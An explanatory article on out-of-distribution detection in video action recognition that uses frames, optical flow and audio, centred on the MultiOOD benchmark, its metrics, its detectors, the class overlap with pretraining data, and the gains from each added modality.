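# Out-of-distribution detection with video, optical flow and audio: the benchmarks, and whether disagreement between modalities signals unfamiliar inputs

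## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from several signals

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes in its training data. Inputs that belong to one of those classes are in-distribution (ID). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) with coining the term. The 2016 paper also turned existing datasets into tests that other researchers could repeat.

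Most work since then has used single images. A video clip contains frames, the motion between them and often a soundtrack. Each of these kinds of input signal about the same event is called a modality. In *MultiOOD*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark for OOD detection with several modalities, and proposed that disagreement between the predictions from different modalities indicates an unfamiliar clip.

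### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

Action recognition means naming what happens in a short clip. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 25 classes, including "dribble" and "draw sword", from HMDB51, a dataset of clips from films and YouTube. They tried three detectors on a clip set in a gym from "sword", a class outside those 25, and all three accepted it as familiar. Doorenbos and colleagues say this is likely because dribbling clips can share the gym setting and because "draw sword" is a very similar class.

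The classifier has no correct answer available for this clip, but it will give one anyway. For each class i the network computes a raw score zᵢ, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities cover only the known classes and always add up to 1. Suppose there are three classes, and the sword clip receives logits of 5.0 for "draw sword", 2.0 for "dribble" and 0.5 for "pour". Softmax gives "draw sword" 94%. If a genuine clip of someone drawing a sword receives 9.0, 6.0 and 4.5, the result is again 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high probability means that one class fits much better than the others, but it may still fit poorly.

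The exponential in softmax also inflates confidence, because it turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image model that confidently labels a crab "clapping". *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that models trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still gave highly confident labels to pictures of house numbers, though only with some random seeds.

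Confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability tends to be lower for unknown inputs than for correctly classified ones, even when both are high. A detector can therefore rank inputs by their top probability, although the percentage itself is misleading.

### Video, optical flow and audio in one classifier

Video frames show the appearance of people, objects, clothing and the room. Optical flow is a map of how each pixel moves between frames. Software computes it from the video (Dong and colleagues used the TV-L1 algorithm), so flow adds no new measurement of the scene. It is useful because it removes detail that doesn't move. If the camera is still, a flow map of the sword clip shows the swing of the arm and little of the gym. Audio is a separate recording, which may contain the clash of metal or only background music.

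The usual network for combining these signals has four parts:

1. **Encoders.** Each modality has its own encoder, a neural network that converts the raw signal into a list of numbers, its features. Dong and colleagues used a video network, SlowFast, for the frames, a reduced version of it for flow, and the ResNet-18 network for audio.
2. **Single-modality heads.** Each encoder passes its features to a small classifier that receives nothing else. This head produces its own logits and, through softmax, its own probabilities.
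3. **Joining.** The network also places the features of all modalities end to end in one long list.
4. **Fused head.** A further classifier takes the joined list and gives the prediction that counts as the model's answer.

With M modalities there are therefore M + 1 heads, and Doorenbos and colleagues write the basic training loss as the sum of M + 1 cross-entropy terms. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Every training clip has a known label, so this loss does not specify what any head should output for a clip without one. For the sword clip, a video head might give "dribble" the highest probability because of the gym, while a flow head gives "draw sword" the highest because of the arm.

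Some existing classifiers lack single-modality heads. Doorenbos and colleagues showed that developers can add these heads to a trained network and then train for one pass through the data.

Dong and colleagues started their video and flow encoders from weights already trained on Kinetics-400, a large action dataset. These encoders may have processed examples of actions that the heads never had as labels. An OOD class is therefore "unknown" only in the sense that it is missing from the labels, and the encoders may still represent it rather well.

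### From a score to a decision

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers train a classifier on in-distribution (ID) data, freeze it, feed it OOD data, compute a score from its output, and measure how well the score separates ID from OOD data. A scoring formula that works without retraining the classifier is called a post-hoc detector.

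By the usual convention, a higher score S(x) means a more familiar input. The detector accepts an input as ID if S(x) is at least a threshold η and flags it as OOD otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets η so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, passes. Setting η this way requires no OOD examples, which matters because developers rarely know what kind of unfamiliar input will turn up.

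The following invented scores, for 20 ID clips and 5 OOD clips, are enough to compute both standard measures.

| Clips | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID (20) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 |
| OOD (5) | 0.89, 0.72, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here, 95% of the ID inputs is 19 clips, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the five OOD clips score above it, at 0.89 and 0.72, so FPR95 is 40%.

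AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 20 ID clips and 5 OOD clips form 100 pairs. Ten ID clips score above the OOD clip at 0.89, 16 above the one at 0.72, 19 above each of those at 0.55 and 0.45, and all 20 above the one at 0.30. The ID clip therefore scores higher in 84 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The digit classifier's confidence on random noise was 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, so Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90%.

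A small change in scores can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the ID clip at 0.60 had scored 0.50 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.50 and a third OOD clip would be accepted. FPR95 would rise to 60%, while AUROC would fall by only one point, to 83%. FPR95 changes more abruptly because its threshold depends on the few least typical ID inputs, and the effect is strongest in small test sets. The two measures can also rank detection scores differently. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 model on house numbers. Compared with softmax confidence, the paper's new score reduced FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59%, but it also reduced AUROC slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

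Neither figure reflects how rare unknown inputs are. In a stream of 10,000 clips of which 10 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% catches about 6 of the 10 and also flags about 500 familiar clips.

### Seven detectors and what they use

The detectors commonly used in video research were all developed for one kind of input at a time, mostly single images. They differ mainly in which part of the network they use to compute their scores.

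Two of the scores use the class probabilities. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, takes the largest one as the score. Generalized entropy (GEN), introduced by Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) in *GEN*, adds up pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ over the most probable classes, with γ between 0 and 1, and takes the negative of the sum. A small γ makes the score very sensitive to slight departures from certainty. With two classes and γ = 0.1, a 99% prediction brings the sum to 72% of its maximum, compared with 8% for ordinary entropy.

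The energy score, from a 2020 paper by Liu, Owens and colleagues, is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ are the logits. The paper defines energy as the negative of this quantity. Unlike softmax, the score keeps the overall size of the logits. In the three-class example above, it is 5.06 for the unknown sword clip and 9.06 for the genuine one, although their softmax probabilities are identical. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy-based scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

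Two more detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) of Sun and colleagues scales each feature list to length 1 and finds the distance to the k-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), is the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. It assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested their own model's features and found that they did not follow such a distribution.

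ViM and ASH use both features and logits. ViM, by Wang and colleagues, finds the directions in which training features vary most and measures how much of a new input's features falls outside them. It rescales this remainder into the logit of an imaginary extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the OOD score. ASH, by Djurisic and colleagues, deletes most of the values in a late layer, for example 90%, and in its main versions scales up the rest or sets them to a constant. The rest of the network then runs as normal, and by default the OOD score is computed with Energy. Doorenbos and colleagues classify ASH as a feature method, whereas Dong and colleagues list it separately as a manipulation of activations.

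Logits and feature-space distances each leave out some information about an input. Wang and colleagues explain that computing logits from features discards variation that does not help to tell the known classes apart, and an unfamiliar input may be unusual in that respect. Distances in feature space may not reflect which class the input resembles. Results therefore depend heavily on the type of unfamiliar input. On one CIFAR-10 model, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 9.24% for Mahalanobis on house numbers and 83.50% on photographs of places. For kNN, the figures were 27.97% and 47.84%.

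*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) confirms on a larger scale that the best group of detectors depends on the network and on how far the unknown images are from the training data. A gain measured with one detector is therefore weak evidence that an added modality or a new training method helps in general.

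In the multimodal setting, Dong and colleagues apply the feature-based detectors to the joined features and the others to the output of the fused head. None of the seven detectors compares the single-modality heads with one another.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use the term for at least three situations, and the right response is different in each.

The first is a new class, also called semantic shift. The sword clip is an example. No label on the list is correct for it, so the system should reject it.

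A known class can also appear under new conditions, such as someone drawing a sword at night, or in a cartoon when all the training clips showed real people. A good classifier should still label these clips "draw sword". Liu, Lochman and Zach call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not the labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted such cases as OOD. They trained a system to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, then tried to detect tweets and weblogs. AUROC was 80% for tweets and only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

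Finally, the signal may be damaged, for example by a failed microphone or corrupted frames, while the action is an ordinary one. A system with several modalities could in principle fall back on those that still work. Disagreement between heads would indicate a broken sensor here, and rejecting the clip as an unknown action would be a mistake.

Hsu et al. (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, found that semantic and non-semantic shifts differ significantly in difficulty for image detectors, so results for one do not carry over to the other. This discussion is mainly about semantic shifts, where inputs come from new classes, and "OOD" refers to these unless stated otherwise. Tests do not always separate the two kinds of shift. When the unknown classes come from a different dataset, the filming conditions usually change too, so a detector may be responding to the camera work as much as to the action.

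## What MultiOOD tests that single-image benchmarks cannot

Every input in an image benchmark for OOD detection is one still picture, so there is no second signal about the same event. MultiOOD uses video clips, with optical flow for all five of its datasets and audio for three of them.

### How image benchmarks work

Single-image benchmarks usually treat a whole dataset as ID and draw the OOD images from other datasets that share none of its classes. *OpenOOD* (2022) brought four such tests and 35 methods into one framework. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

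In their CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trains on the 50,000 official training images. Of the 10,000 official test images, 9,000 serve as ID test data and 1,000 are for tuning. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The test excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images whose content overlaps with CIFAR-10. Another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes, form a separate OOD set for tuning, so that detectors aren't tuned on the classes used to test them. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the OOD training data also appeared in the OOD test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

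Image researchers use "near" and "far" in more than one sense. For CIFAR-10, the grouping depends on what the images show. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for that, so Zhang and colleagues call an OOD set "near" if detectors perform poorly on it.

These tests are still widely used. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, lists the CIFAR tests among the popular choices, and *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses ImageNet subsets of 10, 20 and 100 classes. Some far-OOD tests now leave almost no room for improvement. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal large language model in its detector, and with photographs of food as the ID data, its best setting reached an average AUROC of 99.70% and an FPR95 of 1.29%.

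Other image tests are harder. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, the ID test data also include known classes under changed conditions, such as a blurry photo of a dog. The detector should accept this photo and still reject unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues found this a significant challenge for every approach they tried.

### Why image-text detectors are still tested on images

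Many recent image detectors are also called multimodal because they use networks such as CLIP, which place images and text in a shared space. The developer writes the names of the known classes, and the detector measures how well an image matches each name. These names are the same for every test image, so they add no evidence about the scene. Dong and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had evaluated these detectors only on image benchmarks.

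*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) also calls its task multimodal OOD detection. It proposes a score that depends on a form of disagreement, the angle between a pretrained model's representations and those of the same model after adaptation. This angle reflects how adaptation changed the model, whereas disagreement between a video head and an audio head could reflect a conflict between two recordings of one event.

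### Five video datasets and two kinds of test

Tests with unfamiliar actions existed before MultiOOD. The appendices of *Enlarging Instance-specific and Class-specific Information for Open-set Action Recognition* (Cen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describe one that uses all 101 classes of UCF101 as ID and takes OOD clips from HMDB51 and MiT-v2. MultiOOD combines tests of this kind with splits within a single dataset, and provides several modalities for each clip.

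| Dataset | Footage | Clips | Classes | Audio | Near-OOD split (known/unknown) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (subset) | Kitchen work, from the wearer's viewpoint | 4,871 | 8 | Yes | 4/4 |
| HAC | Humans, animals and cartoon figures | 3,381 | 7 | Yes | None |
| HMDB51 | Films and YouTube | 6,766 | 51 | No | 25/26 |
| UCF101 | YouTube | 13,320 | 101 | No | 50/51 |
| Kinetics-600 (subset) | Ten-second YouTube clips | 57,205 | 229 | Yes | 129/100 |

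MultiOOD contains 85,543 clips, two thirds of them from Kinetics-600. Dong and colleagues themselves computed the optical flow for the Kinetics-600 clips, at 24 frames per second. Each of these clips has one flow file for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement.

For the Near-OOD tests, Dong and colleagues divided the classes of a dataset at random into known and unknown. The network trains on the known classes and is then tested on clips from both groups. All the clips come from the same dataset, so the general style of filming should not reveal which ones are unknown. This is stricter than OpenOOD's near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, where the unknown images come from other datasets.

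In the Far-OOD tests, the unknown classes come from different datasets:

| ID dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---:|---|
| HMDB51 | 43 | UCF101 (70), EPIC-Kitchens (8), HAC (7), Kinetics-600 (229) |
| Kinetics-600 | 229 | UCF101 (90), EPIC-Kitchens (8), HAC (7), HMDB51 (51) |

The class counts are lower than in the first table wherever Dong and colleagues removed overlapping classes. HAC and HMDB51 both include eating, drinking and running. HAC has only seven classes, so they removed eight from HMDB51 instead: "chew", "climb stairs", "drink", "eat", "pick", "pour", "ride horse" and "run". They also dropped 31 classes from UCF101 when HMDB51 was the ID dataset, and 11 when Kinetics-600 was. They chose the 229 Kinetics-600 classes to limit overlap with the other datasets.

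Unlike OpenOOD, MultiOOD does not set aside separate OOD classes for tuning. Its Near-OOD splits use every class in the datasets as either known or unknown, so none is left over. Anyone who tunes a detector on unknown clips has to use the test classes or bring in other data.

Other researchers have since adopted the splits. *M3OOD* (2025) uses them with video and flow to study how to choose a detector automatically. The published Far-OOD results cover only video and flow because HMDB51 and UCF101 lack audio. Doorenbos and colleagues added a Far-OOD test with all three modalities, using four EPIC-Kitchens classes as ID and Kinetics-600 as OOD.

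### What becomes testable with several signals

Some actions differ mainly in movement, such as "put" and "take" or "open" and "close" in EPIC-Kitchens. A photograph of a hand holding a cup just above a table fits both "put" and "take". If one is known and the other unknown, a detector needs the direction of movement to tell them apart, which a still image does not show. Sound can provide further evidence, such as running water while someone washes a plate.

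The modalities come from the same clips, so a researcher can measure what each one contributes by leaving it out and retraining the network, with the classes and test clips unchanged. Dong and colleagues compared video, flow and audio this way, and found that video and flow together detected unknown actions better on HMDB51 than either did alone.

Researchers can also train on two modalities and withhold one at test time. Dong and colleagues did this on HMDB51 25/26. They trained the network with A2D and NP-Mix, two methods that push the single-modality heads to disagree, then scored each clip by the energy of the remaining modality's head.

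| Training | Input at test time | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Video only | Video | 83.14% |
| Flow only | Flow | 75.51% |
| Video and flow, with A2D and NP-Mix | Video | 86.48% |
| Video and flow, with A2D and NP-Mix | Flow | 77.23% |
| Video and flow, with A2D and NP-Mix | Video and flow | 88.91% |

The jointly trained video head had an FPR95 about a sixth lower than that of a network trained on video alone. The comparison includes no jointly trained network without A2D and NP-Mix, so the improvement could come from joint training, from those losses, or from both.

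Most important for the disagreement hypothesis, every clip produces a prediction from each modality. If the video head predicts "dribble" and the flow head predicts "draw sword", a researcher can measure the distance between their class probabilities. A photograph provides only one signal, so the nearest equivalent is to compare two models, or the same model on two altered copies of the image. Disagreement then comes from the models or the alterations.

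### Optical flow depends on the video

Video and flow are the only pair of modalities available in all five datasets, and they do not come from separate sensors. If V is the complete sequence of frames, F the flow and Y the action, then F is a function of V, and

P(Y | V, F) = P(Y | V).

A perfect classifier with access to every frame would therefore get no additional information from flow. Real networks can still benefit because flow isolates movement. An encoder that receives only some of the frames may also benefit from flow computed on the others.

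Video and flow heads can still disagree, as in the sword example, so the pair is suitable for testing whether different views of the same recording diverge on unknown actions. It is less suitable for testing whether independent sensors diverge, because an out-of-focus camera or a dark room degrades both the frames and the flow, and the two heads may then make related mistakes.

The missing-modality results have a similar limit. A system could keep the video and skip computing flow to save time. But a camera failure would not leave flow available without video, because flow is computed from the video frames.

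Tests with audio come closer to comparing independent sensors, but only EPIC-Kitchens and Kinetics-600 have both audio and a Near-OOD split. And if the soundtrack is unrelated to the action, disagreement between audio and video is weak evidence that the action is unfamiliar.

### New classes often come with new filming conditions

The Far-OOD tests that use EPIC-Kitchens as the unknown data have the most obvious change in camera work, because the clips show hands and worktops from the wearer's viewpoint. With HMDB51 as the ID dataset, Dong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.70% for the energy score on EPIC-Kitchens clips, compared with 87.95% on UCF101. When the known and unknown classes both came from EPIC-Kitchens, the AUROC was 68.29%. That last result comes from a different network with different known classes, so the gap between it and the 97.70% doesn't directly measure the effect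 of viewpoint. Even so, the 97.70% is not reliable evidence of skill at recognising new actions.

Far-OOD can be harder than Near-OOD. With Kinetics-600 as the known dataset, the energy score reached an AUROC of 75.49% on the Near-OOD split, but only 71.75% on HMDB51 and 71.49% on UCF101, which are Far-OOD. The Far-OOD network had 229 known classes and the Near-OOD network had 129, which may explain part of the difference. MultiOOD assigns the two names by where the unknown clips come from, not by difficulty as OpenOOD does for ImageNet.

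MultiOOD also does not test known actions under new conditions, so it cannot show whether a detector would wrongly reject such clips. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with MMDG-Bench, which keeps the classes the same but changes the kitchen or replaces people with cartoon figures, for example. *MMDG-Bench* (2026) is a separate benchmark with the same name and a similar purpose.

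### Many actions are recognisable from the background

A network can guess that a video shows swimming from the pool alone, before anyone moves. A network that relies on such cues has a static bias, meaning that it recognises the place or the objects and may largely ignore the action. It may accept an unknown action as known because the gym is familiar, as happened with the sword clip. It may also flag an unknown action correctly, but only because the place is unfamiliar.

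In MultiOOD's experiments, leaving out video reduced accuracy much more on Kinetics-600 than on EPIC-Kitchens. On Kinetics-600, a network using video, flow and audio labelled 80.33% of the known clips correctly, while one using only flow and audio labelled 56.18% correctly, a drop of 24 points. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy dropped only about 5 points, from 73.13% to 67.91%. This difference is what we would expect if the setting were much more informative in Kinetics-600's YouTube clips than in EPIC-Kitchens' kitchen clips. Background cannot account for the whole drop on Kinetics-600, though, because frames also show objects and posture, and the video encoder can use movement.

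More direct evidence of static bias in OOD detection comes from masking static patches in the frames. This made several detectors better at recognising unfamiliar actions, evidently because the static content had been misleading them.

UCF101 may be especially prone to the problem because its 13,320 clips come from only about 2,500 videos, roughly 25 per class, and several clips may show the same person in the same room. In contrast, all clips in the EPIC-Kitchens subset come from one participant, as *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes, so the surroundings give little help in telling "put" from "take". Of the four Near-OOD tests, this one has the fewest background cues for a network to exploit. But the subset is also small, and the network often mislabels even the known actions, so a low detection score there has more than one possible cause.

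### The encoders had already learned many of the "unknown" classes

Kinetics-400, the pretraining data for the video and flow encoders, contains 306,245 labelled clips in 400 classes, according to *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017). Many of its classes are also in UCF101 and HMDB51.

Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, counted the overlap by comparing class names and by running a Kinetics-trained model on the clips to see which labels it gave. Running the model revealed matches that the names alone would miss, such as "typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics. They also counted partial matches, such as "cricket shot" with "playing cricket" in Kinetics. They did not count "pizza tossing", because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics class "making pizza".

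By their count, Kinetics-400 covers 70 of the 101 UCF101 classes and 29 of the 51 HMDB51 classes. *All About Knowledge Graphs for Actions* (2020) gives higher figures, 78 and 39. These totals set a minimum for MultiOOD. Only 31 UCF101 classes are free of overlap by the lower count, so at least 20 of the 51 unknown classes in UCF101 50/51 must have been in the pretraining data. The same subtraction works for the other tests:

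| Unknown classes | Number | Minimum already in Kinetics-400, lower count | Minimum already in Kinetics-400, higher count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCF101, Near-OOD | 51 | 20 | 28 |
| HMDB51, Near-OOD | 26 | 4 | 14 |
| UCF101, Far-OOD with HMDB51 as ID | 70 | 39 | 47 |
| UCF101, Far-OOD with Kinetics-600 as ID | 90 | 59 | 67 |
| HMDB51, Far-OOD with Kinetics-600 as ID | 51 | 29 | 39 |

The true numbers are probably higher for the Near-OOD splits. Under the lower count, a random split would on average put about 35 previously seen classes among the 51 unknown classes in UCF101 and about 15 among the 26 in HMDB51.

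Kinetics-600 is different. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2018) reports that 368 of the 400 original classes carried over unchanged, and lists 232 that were new or renamed. Dong and colleagues' paper does not name its 229 classes, but they may come almost entirely from that list. Removing the three that are also HAC classes ("sleeping", "watching tv" and "opening door") leaves exactly 229. The folder listing on Dong and colleagues' dataset page begins with "acting in play", which is also the first entry in the list. Only 11 UCF101 classes overlapped with the chosen subset, far fewer than the 70 that Gowda and colleagues matched to Kinetics-400.

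If this inference is right, few of the 100 unknown classes in Kinetics-600 129/100 appeared in pretraining. Some may have, because some "new" classes are old ones that were renamed or split, as when "hugging" became "hugging baby" and "hugging (not baby)". *Elaborative Rehearsal for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (2021) checked which videos the two versions share and found 220 classes that were really new, so about a dozen of the 232 contain old material.

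Nobody appears to have measured how this overlap affects MultiOOD scores. The closest evidence comes from zero-shot recognition, where a model has to name actions that were not among its training classes. Gowda and colleagues compared random splits with a split whose test classes do not occur in Kinetics-400. On HMDB51, the accuracy of a method that includes an OOD detector fell from 30.6% on the random splits to 21.7% on the new one. The accuracy of another method, whose encoder was trained without the overlapping classes, fell only from 33.2% to 31.5%. The new test classes therefore seem to be slightly harder, but most of the larger drop probably comes from losing the overlap. *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (2022) kept the test set fixed and changed the training data. Removing 36 overlapping classes from the 700 in a later version of Kinetics lowered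 accuracy on UCF101 from 69.2% to 58.7%.

OOD detection may benefit in a similar way. An encoder that has learned "archery" from labelled clips will tend to group archery clips together, away from other actions, which can make them easier for a detector to separate from the known classes. The energy score's AUROC was 96.06% on UCF101 50/51, where many unknown classes appeared in pretraining, and 75.49% on Kinetics-600 129/100, where probably few did. But Kinetics-600 also has more known classes and more varied footage, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A better test on UCF101 would use the split by Gowda and colleagues, with the 70 overlapping classes as known and the other 31 as unknown.

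## How much each added modality helps

The clearest gain in MultiOOD comes from adding optical flow to video on HMDB51. Dong and colleagues compared networks that received video, flow or both, all trained on the 25 known classes with the ordinary classification loss. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Detector | Video | Flow | Video and flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy | 64.05 / 83.14 | 71.46 / 75.51 | 43.36 / 87.46 |
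| MSP | 60.78 / 84.39 | 70.37 / 72.97 | 44.66 / 87.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 51.20 / 81.25 | 89.98 / 59.38 | 40.31 / 85.28 |

With the energy score, adding flow to video lowers FPR95 by about 21 points. Adding flow can help even when it is a poor signal by itself. The Mahalanobis detector is not far above chance on flow alone, yet its FPR95 is 11 points lower with the combined network than with the video network. Dong and colleagues conclude that merely including more modalities brings substantial improvements, but their results on other datasets are more mixed.

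### Pairs and triples on EPIC-Kitchens and Kinetics-600

Dong and colleagues tested every pair of modalities, and all three together, on these two datasets. The tables show the Near-OOD results without special training, again as FPR95 and AUROC.

**EPIC-Kitchens 4/4**

| Input | Energy | ASH | GEN | kNN | ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video, flow | 76.68 / 68.29 | 76.87 / 67.92 | 76.87 / 68.52 | 75.93 / 63.60 | 77.05 / 65.60 |
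| Video, audio | 69.59 / 73.58 | 75.75 / 63.89 | 69.22 / 69.04 | 97.20 / 31.97 | 92.35 / 37.10 |
| Audio, flow | 73.88 / 62.59 | 78.36 / 60.74 | 74.25 / 61.48 | 89.55 / 45.84 | 84.33 / 45.99 |
| All three | 69.22 / 72.39 | 70.52 / 69.70 | 70.34 / 70.99 | 80.22 / 60.56 | 76.12 / 59.03 |

**Kinetics-600 129/100**

| Input | Energy | ASH | GEN | kNN | ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video, flow | 68.75 / 75.49 | 69.24 / 76.16 | 69.03 / 75.33 | 68.67 / 74.64 | 68.77 / 75.47 |
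| Video, audio | 65.69 / 76.68 | 63.32 / 78.04 | 66.18 / 77.65 | 77.38 / 64.36 | 65.77 / 76.69 |
| Audio, flow | 77.76 / 65.07 | 77.27 / 65.43 | 77.46 / 64.73 | 92.02 / 50.70 | 77.78 / 65.09 |
| All three | 66.42 / 76.60 | 63.48 / 78.11 | 64.24 / 77.54 | 75.03 / 65.97 | 66.38 / 76.59 |

Video helps most. With the Energy score, adding video to audio and flow raises AUROC by about 10 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 12 on Kinetics-600. Adding audio to video and flow raises it by 4 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1 on Kinetics-600. Adding flow to video and audio lowers AUROC slightly on both datasets, and on Kinetics-600 it also worsens FPR95, from 65.69% to 66.42%.

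The three-way network has the lowest FPR95 in four of the ten combinations of dataset and detector, and the highest AUROC in three. Some of these differences are tiny. The FPR95 values for EPIC-Kitchens are all multiples of 1/536, which suggests the test had 536 unknown clips. If so, the three-way network's advantage over video and audio under Energy (69.22% against 69.59%) is two clips.

Under Energy and GEN, video with audio detects out-of-distribution inputs better than video with flow on both datasets. Better classification of known actions can't explain this on EPIC-Kitchens, where accuracy was slightly lower with audio (71.08%) than with flow (71.46%). Audio may have the advantage because it is a separate recording, whereas flow is computed from the video frames. But MultiOOD includes no video-only results for these datasets, so we don't know how much audio or flow improves on video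 alone.

Research on recognizing known actions in new settings also finds that a third modality has little effect under ordinary training. For MMDG-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for such conditions, Dong and colleagues tuned each method and averaged its results over three training runs. In an unfamiliar kitchen, ordinary training reached 63.02% accuracy with video, flow and audio, and 62.88% with only video and flow. On HAC, where the test actors were of a new kind, such as cartoon figures, accuracy was 67.89% with all three modalities and 68.93% with only video and audio. These accuracies are for known classes, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

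Adding a third modality can help more with other training methods. *Towards Multimodal Open-Set Domain Generalization and Adaptation through Self-supervision* (2024) describes a method that also trains the network to reconstruct one modality's features from another's and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from those features. In its EPIC-Kitchens tests, which include unknown classes, the method did better with all three modalities than with any pair. In MultiOOD, after training with A2D and NP-Mix, the three-modality network's FPR95 under Energy was 62.69% on EPIC-Kitchens, about 5 points lower than the best pair's. On Kinetics-600, with the same training, it did about as well as the network using only video and flow.

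### Why kNN falls below chance with audio

With video and audio from EPIC-Kitchens, kNN had an AUROC of only 31.97%, meaning that in 68% of pairs of one known and one unknown clip, the unknown clip was closer to the training data. The energy score reached 73.58% on the same network, so the classifier's output contained useful information that the feature distances did not capture.

kNN does worse in every combination that includes audio than it does with video and flow. ViM also uses features, and it fails in the same way on EPIC-Kitchens. On Kinetics-600 its results are almost identical to Energy's, probably because its feature component had little influence there.

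The way kNN measures distance suggests an explanation. Let v and a be the video and audio features of one clip, and v′ and a′ those of another. The squared distance between the joined lists is

‖v − v′‖² + ‖a − a′‖².

The modality with larger values contributes more to this sum, whether or not it helps identify the action. The energy score is less prone to this problem because the fused head learns a weight for each feature and can give uninformative features small weights.

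kNN normally scales each feature list to length 1, but scaling the joined list as a whole leaves the proportions between modalities unchanged. Suppose the audio part of every clip is three times as long as the video part. The similarity between two clips is then 0.1 times their video similarity plus 0.9 times their audio similarity. Take a known clip whose nearest training example has a video similarity of 0.9 and an audio similarity of 0.5. Its total is 0.54. An unknown clip might have a video similarity of only 0.3 but an audio similarity of 0.7, because the same extractor fan is running. Its total is 0.66, so kNN treats it as more familiar.

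Some evidence suggests that audio features can be this large. Planamente, Plizzari and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain First Person Audio-Visual Action Recognition through Relative Norm Alignment*, trained an audio-visual network on EPIC-Kitchens and found that audio features dominated visual ones under the ordinary loss. They also point out that someone may "take" an object silently, leaving only background noise in the audio.

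Audio would need larger feature values than video to dominate, because it probably has fewer features. *SimMMDG* (2023), which uses similar encoders, lists 2,304 features for video and 512 for audio. With those counts, the typical audio value would have to be about twice as large as the typical video value for the two modalities to contribute equally, and larger still for audio to dominate. Dong and colleagues do not report the feature sizes in their MultiOOD networks, so this explanation of the kNN result is an inference.

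Differences in feature scale between modalities are unlikely to be the only reason distance-based detectors fail. With video and flow but no audio, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 42.99% on EPIC-Kitchens and 35.83% on Kinetics-600. Mahalanobis adjusts for the spread of the features, which should stop one modality from dominating just because its numbers are large. A network trained only to separate the known classes may place unknown actions close to them for reasons unrelated to scale.

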